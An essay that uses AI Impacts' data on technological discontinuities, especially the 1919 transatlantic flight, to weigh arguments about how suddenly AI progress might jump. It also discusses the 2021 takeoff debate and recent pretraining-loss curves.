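AI Impacts studied cases like the 1919 flight to get a starting estimate of how likely a sudden jump in AI progress is. If large jumps are rare across technologies, nobody should expect one around the arrival of human-level AI without a special reason. AI Impacts had made this argument by March 2018, when it had verified only about five discontinuities equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. It called the base rate of such jumps across technologies "extremely low". It also reviewed eleven arguments for treating AGI as an exception and found none convincing, although it considered the question open.

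Two of the eleven describe something much like the flight, which was not yet among the group's documented cases. One is about thresholds, and its example is that boats might improve steadily for years and then become able to reach the next island. AI Impacts replied that people who see a big reward just past a threshold will keep spending to reach it until the cost has used up most of the gain. A technical measure such as speed may then jump, but value for money won't. The Atlantic contest fits this reply fairly well. The speed record quadrupled, but passengers could not yet buy tickets, and by Brown's account the firms generally spent far more than the prize was worth.

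The other argument, about uneven skills, is that a machine has to be good enough at every part of a job before it can replace a person, and by then it may be far better than the person at some parts. Aeroplanes replaced liners in a similar way, because they were already much faster by the time they had the range to cross the Atlantic. AI Impacts answered that new processes replace old ones all the time, so if large jumps are rare, this mechanism can't cause them often. It conceded that the argument would be stronger if there were a pattern of such jumps that AI Impacts had missed. The 1919 flight is one such jump, and the 1858 telegraph cable is arguably another. Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, but they make the argument look stronger than it did in 2018.

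### The totals in 2020

By April 2020 the group had checked 38 trends, and Grace thought discontinuities were more common than she had previously believed, "though still not that common". So many suggested examples had turned out not to be discontinuities that she had concluded they were rare. Then the group received better suggestions and found jumps in places where it wasn't looking for them. Its more systematic method also picked up many jumps that don't stand out on a graph, though Grace was unsure how much those matter.

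AI Impacts gives these totals:

| | At least 10 years | Large (at least 100 years) | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 12 (32%) |
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

The average trend had a large robust discontinuity about once every thousand years. But these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress on average, and 38% in the trends that had at least one.

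At 0.1% a year, the chance of a large robust jump in a given trend is about 1% per decade. Someone who followed twenty unrelated trends for a decade would have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one such jump. This matters for AI because people follow dozens of measures of it, though many of them move together.

### Why 32% is at most an upper bound

AI Impacts looked for inventions that seemed to have caused a jump, asked the public for more (it offered a bounty in 2015), and then picked measures on which each invention might show up. Because this selection was not random, Grace says the 32% could at best suggest an upper limit for technology in general. However, some of the trends cover only short periods, so the group may have missed jumps outside them, which would make the figure too low.

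The entries on the list also overlap a lot. The four Atlantic events come from three trends, the speeds at which passengers, messages and weapons crossed the ocean. The 1919 flight counts as a 351-year discontinuity in two of them, because an aircraft that could carry two men could also carry a bomb. Until the missile of 1957, the passenger and weapon records were nearly the same list of crossings.

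The double counting means there is less independent evidence than there appears to be, but it barely changes the percentage of trends with a large robust discontinuity. Without the flight, 11 of the 38 trends (29%) would still have one, because a missile also produced one in the weapons trend. Merging the three Atlantic trends into one gives 10 of 36 (28%), and leaving them out gives 9 of 35 (26%). The way AI Impacts found its trends is a much bigger problem, and nobody can correct for it using the same 38 trends.

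### Two ways to use the flight

Someone who expects a sudden takeoff can point out that earlier Atlantic crossing speeds didn't show what aeroplanes could do, and that something similar could happen with AI. Suppose an AI system knows more and works faster than any human researcher but can't finish a long project without supervision. Its strengths would add only a little to the world's research until it could finish such projects on its own, and then all of them would contribute at once.

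Someone who expects a gradual takeoff can reply that anyone could have watched aeroplanes improve, and that the jump appears only on a narrow measure. Grace's data give this reply some support. Her 16 trends in "product features", such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. A score on a single skill probably resembles a product feature more than the total value of what AI produces does. Neither of the two AI trends in the collection, chess and image recognition, had a discontinuity of ten years or more. Chess programs improved so steadily that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

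Alcock and Brown also gained very little of the decisive advantage that people fear from a sudden AI takeoff. Their flight put the speed record 351 years ahead of the previous trend, but a rival team was testing its own aircraft nearby.

### Sempere's fifty technologies

A better estimate would start from technologies that were not chosen for their discontinuities. In *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) rated 50 entries from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, including ceramics, condoms and roller coasters. Nineteen plausibly had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Sempere rated 12 of the possible discontinuities as big, or 24% of the 50 entries. Guessing that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test lowers the figure to 8%.

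These are quick judgments, based mostly on reading Wikipedia, and Sempere suspected that a person interested in discontinuities would see too many of them. For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large robust discontinuity to about 30%, but admitted that the adjustment had no principled basis.

Aviation is one of the 12, but Sempere's entry is about the Wright brothers and doesn't mention 1919. Sempere calls them "more analytical and capable than any before them". This view of the brothers is almost the reverse of Grace's result for the Wright Flyer. Sempere asked whether people learned to fly abruptly, and AI Impacts asked how fast they crossed the Atlantic. Both studies count aviation as a case of discontinuous progress, but for events sixteen years apart.

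### The argument over gradualism in 2021

In the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI. He expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects a much more sudden change, went through the essay in September 2021. In their published conversation, Yudkowsky granted that people can always find a continuous part of a process. But he thought this was no protection against sudden change, because "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways". He said the Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew at a fifth of the speed.

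The 1919 flight partly fits this description. The Vimy was the first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic non-stop, but many slower aeroplanes had already flown long distances over land.

Christiano, Ngo and colleagues continued the argument that autumn, again using the Wright Flyer as their example rather than Alcock and Brown. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, suggested that the two sides compared the Flyer to different stages of AI development. On Yudkowsky's view, the first AGI is like the Flyer, which didn't need a precedent to fly. On Christiano's, AI's Flyer was AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and the rest is gradual improvement, like the long development of commercial aviation. If Christiano's version is right, the 1919 flight belongs to that later period, and gradual improvement after an invention can evidently still include a 351-year jump in transatlantic travel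 speed.

They also disagreed about whether history is relevant at all. Rob Bensinger, another of Yudkowsky's colleagues, argued that what AGI can do depends on how intelligence works, and that the history of boats and buildings has almost no bearing on it. He compared relying on base rates to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, found this fairly compelling, but thought past cases could still show how rare great leaps of insight are and how people misjudge new technology. Ngo's point seems right to me only as it applies to inventors, because past inventions can't settle how powerful a new one will be.

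When the transcript appeared that December, Sempere commented that 24% was far higher than the 5% several speakers had been using. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, replied that 24% was reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but that the argument was about a jump specifically around human-level ability. Spread evenly over a century, 24% leaves only about 2.4% for any one decade. Shah added that people had worked on AI for sixty years and were now putting in a lot of effort, so they had probably already found most of the easy gains. Shah also argued that nobody could name anything that ought to cause a jump, and that the jump under discussion was much bigger than most of Sempere's. For these reasons, Shah's estimate was well below 5%, before any allowance for being wrong. Shah took Sempere's aviation entry to mean the step from no flight to flight, and thought it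 had little relevance because few people had been working on the problem and the Flyer changed little that people cared about.

The Atlantic flight is a harder case for Shah than the Wright brothers are. The jump in speed came when aeroplanes first had the range to cross, so its timing wasn't random. If human-level ability is a similar threshold, spreading the probability evenly is a mistake. Shah doubted that human-level ability is such a threshold, and compared it to the first bridge longer than ten metres, which nobody would expect to be a turning point. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI has a threshold ahead of it that matters as the width of the Atlantic did.

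The other difficulty is how much effort was already going into a field before the jump. In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from perhaps a quarter of the data its predecessor needed. Yudkowsky thought the last step to AGI could also come from an area few people had worked on. Christiano said he would be surprised by a giant jump only where many people were already making slow, steady progress, and few had been competing on that Atari test.

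Transatlantic shipping before 1909 was a field of that sort, and the jump in speed came from outside it. Christiano could fairly answer that aircraft manufacture was a big, well-funded industry by 1919. He expected AI to be similar, with more work going into whatever transforms the world than went into language models in 2021. The leading systems of 2026 are still language models, with far more funding than in 2021, so he has been right on that point so far.

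### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

Christiano also predicted in 2021 that progress in machine learning would become less jumpy as the field grew. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) helps to test this by publishing figures for the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare their losses and use them in shared safety standards.

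Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, when the trend changed. It then fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

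This is a change of rate, and so far not a large jump in AI Impacts' sense. Nine months at the new pace lowers the loss by about 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old pace. That puts OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend, less than half of what AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity, and OpenAI took more than one model to gain that lead. If the new pace held, the lead would reach ten years in the autumn of 2027 and a hundred in about 2042, but AI Impacts would have started a new trend long before then. However, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet at the break, which assumes there was no jump there.

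A forecaster who trusted the old trend would still have been badly wrong about 2026, much like one who expected transatlantic speeds after 1919 to keep rising as slowly as they had with ocean liners. These data are compatible with Christiano's prediction about jumps, but they give little reason to forecast by extending a smooth trend.

In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Finished models could therefore improve faster or more slowly than their loss suggests.

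Measures of finished models show smaller changes. In November 2026, nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), looked at an index that combines many tests of ability. On that index, OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-time speed-up at different dates. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found faster progress around the time reasoning models appeared, but no acceleration on a test that gives a model only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. As with aeroplanes before 1919, whether progress looks abrupt depends a good deal on which measure people follow.

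The closest parallel to the flight comes from gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong. *gw's Shortform* argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that a model released around March 2026 then brought two years of research into use at once. gw doesn't claim to know this, but treats it as the default explanation. On this account, the research kept improving, as aeroplanes had before the flight, while something else kept the improvements from showing up in the record.

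A rough calculation suggests that a backlog of this size could be enough. Suppose the loss didn't fall at all during two of the three and a half years before the break. Normal progress would then have lowered it by about 0.05 a year, and two years of stored-up research would lower it by about 0.1. Together with normal progress, that would sustain the 2026 pace for roughly a year. If the loss is still falling as fast in late 2027, OpenAI must have found something beyond the backlog.
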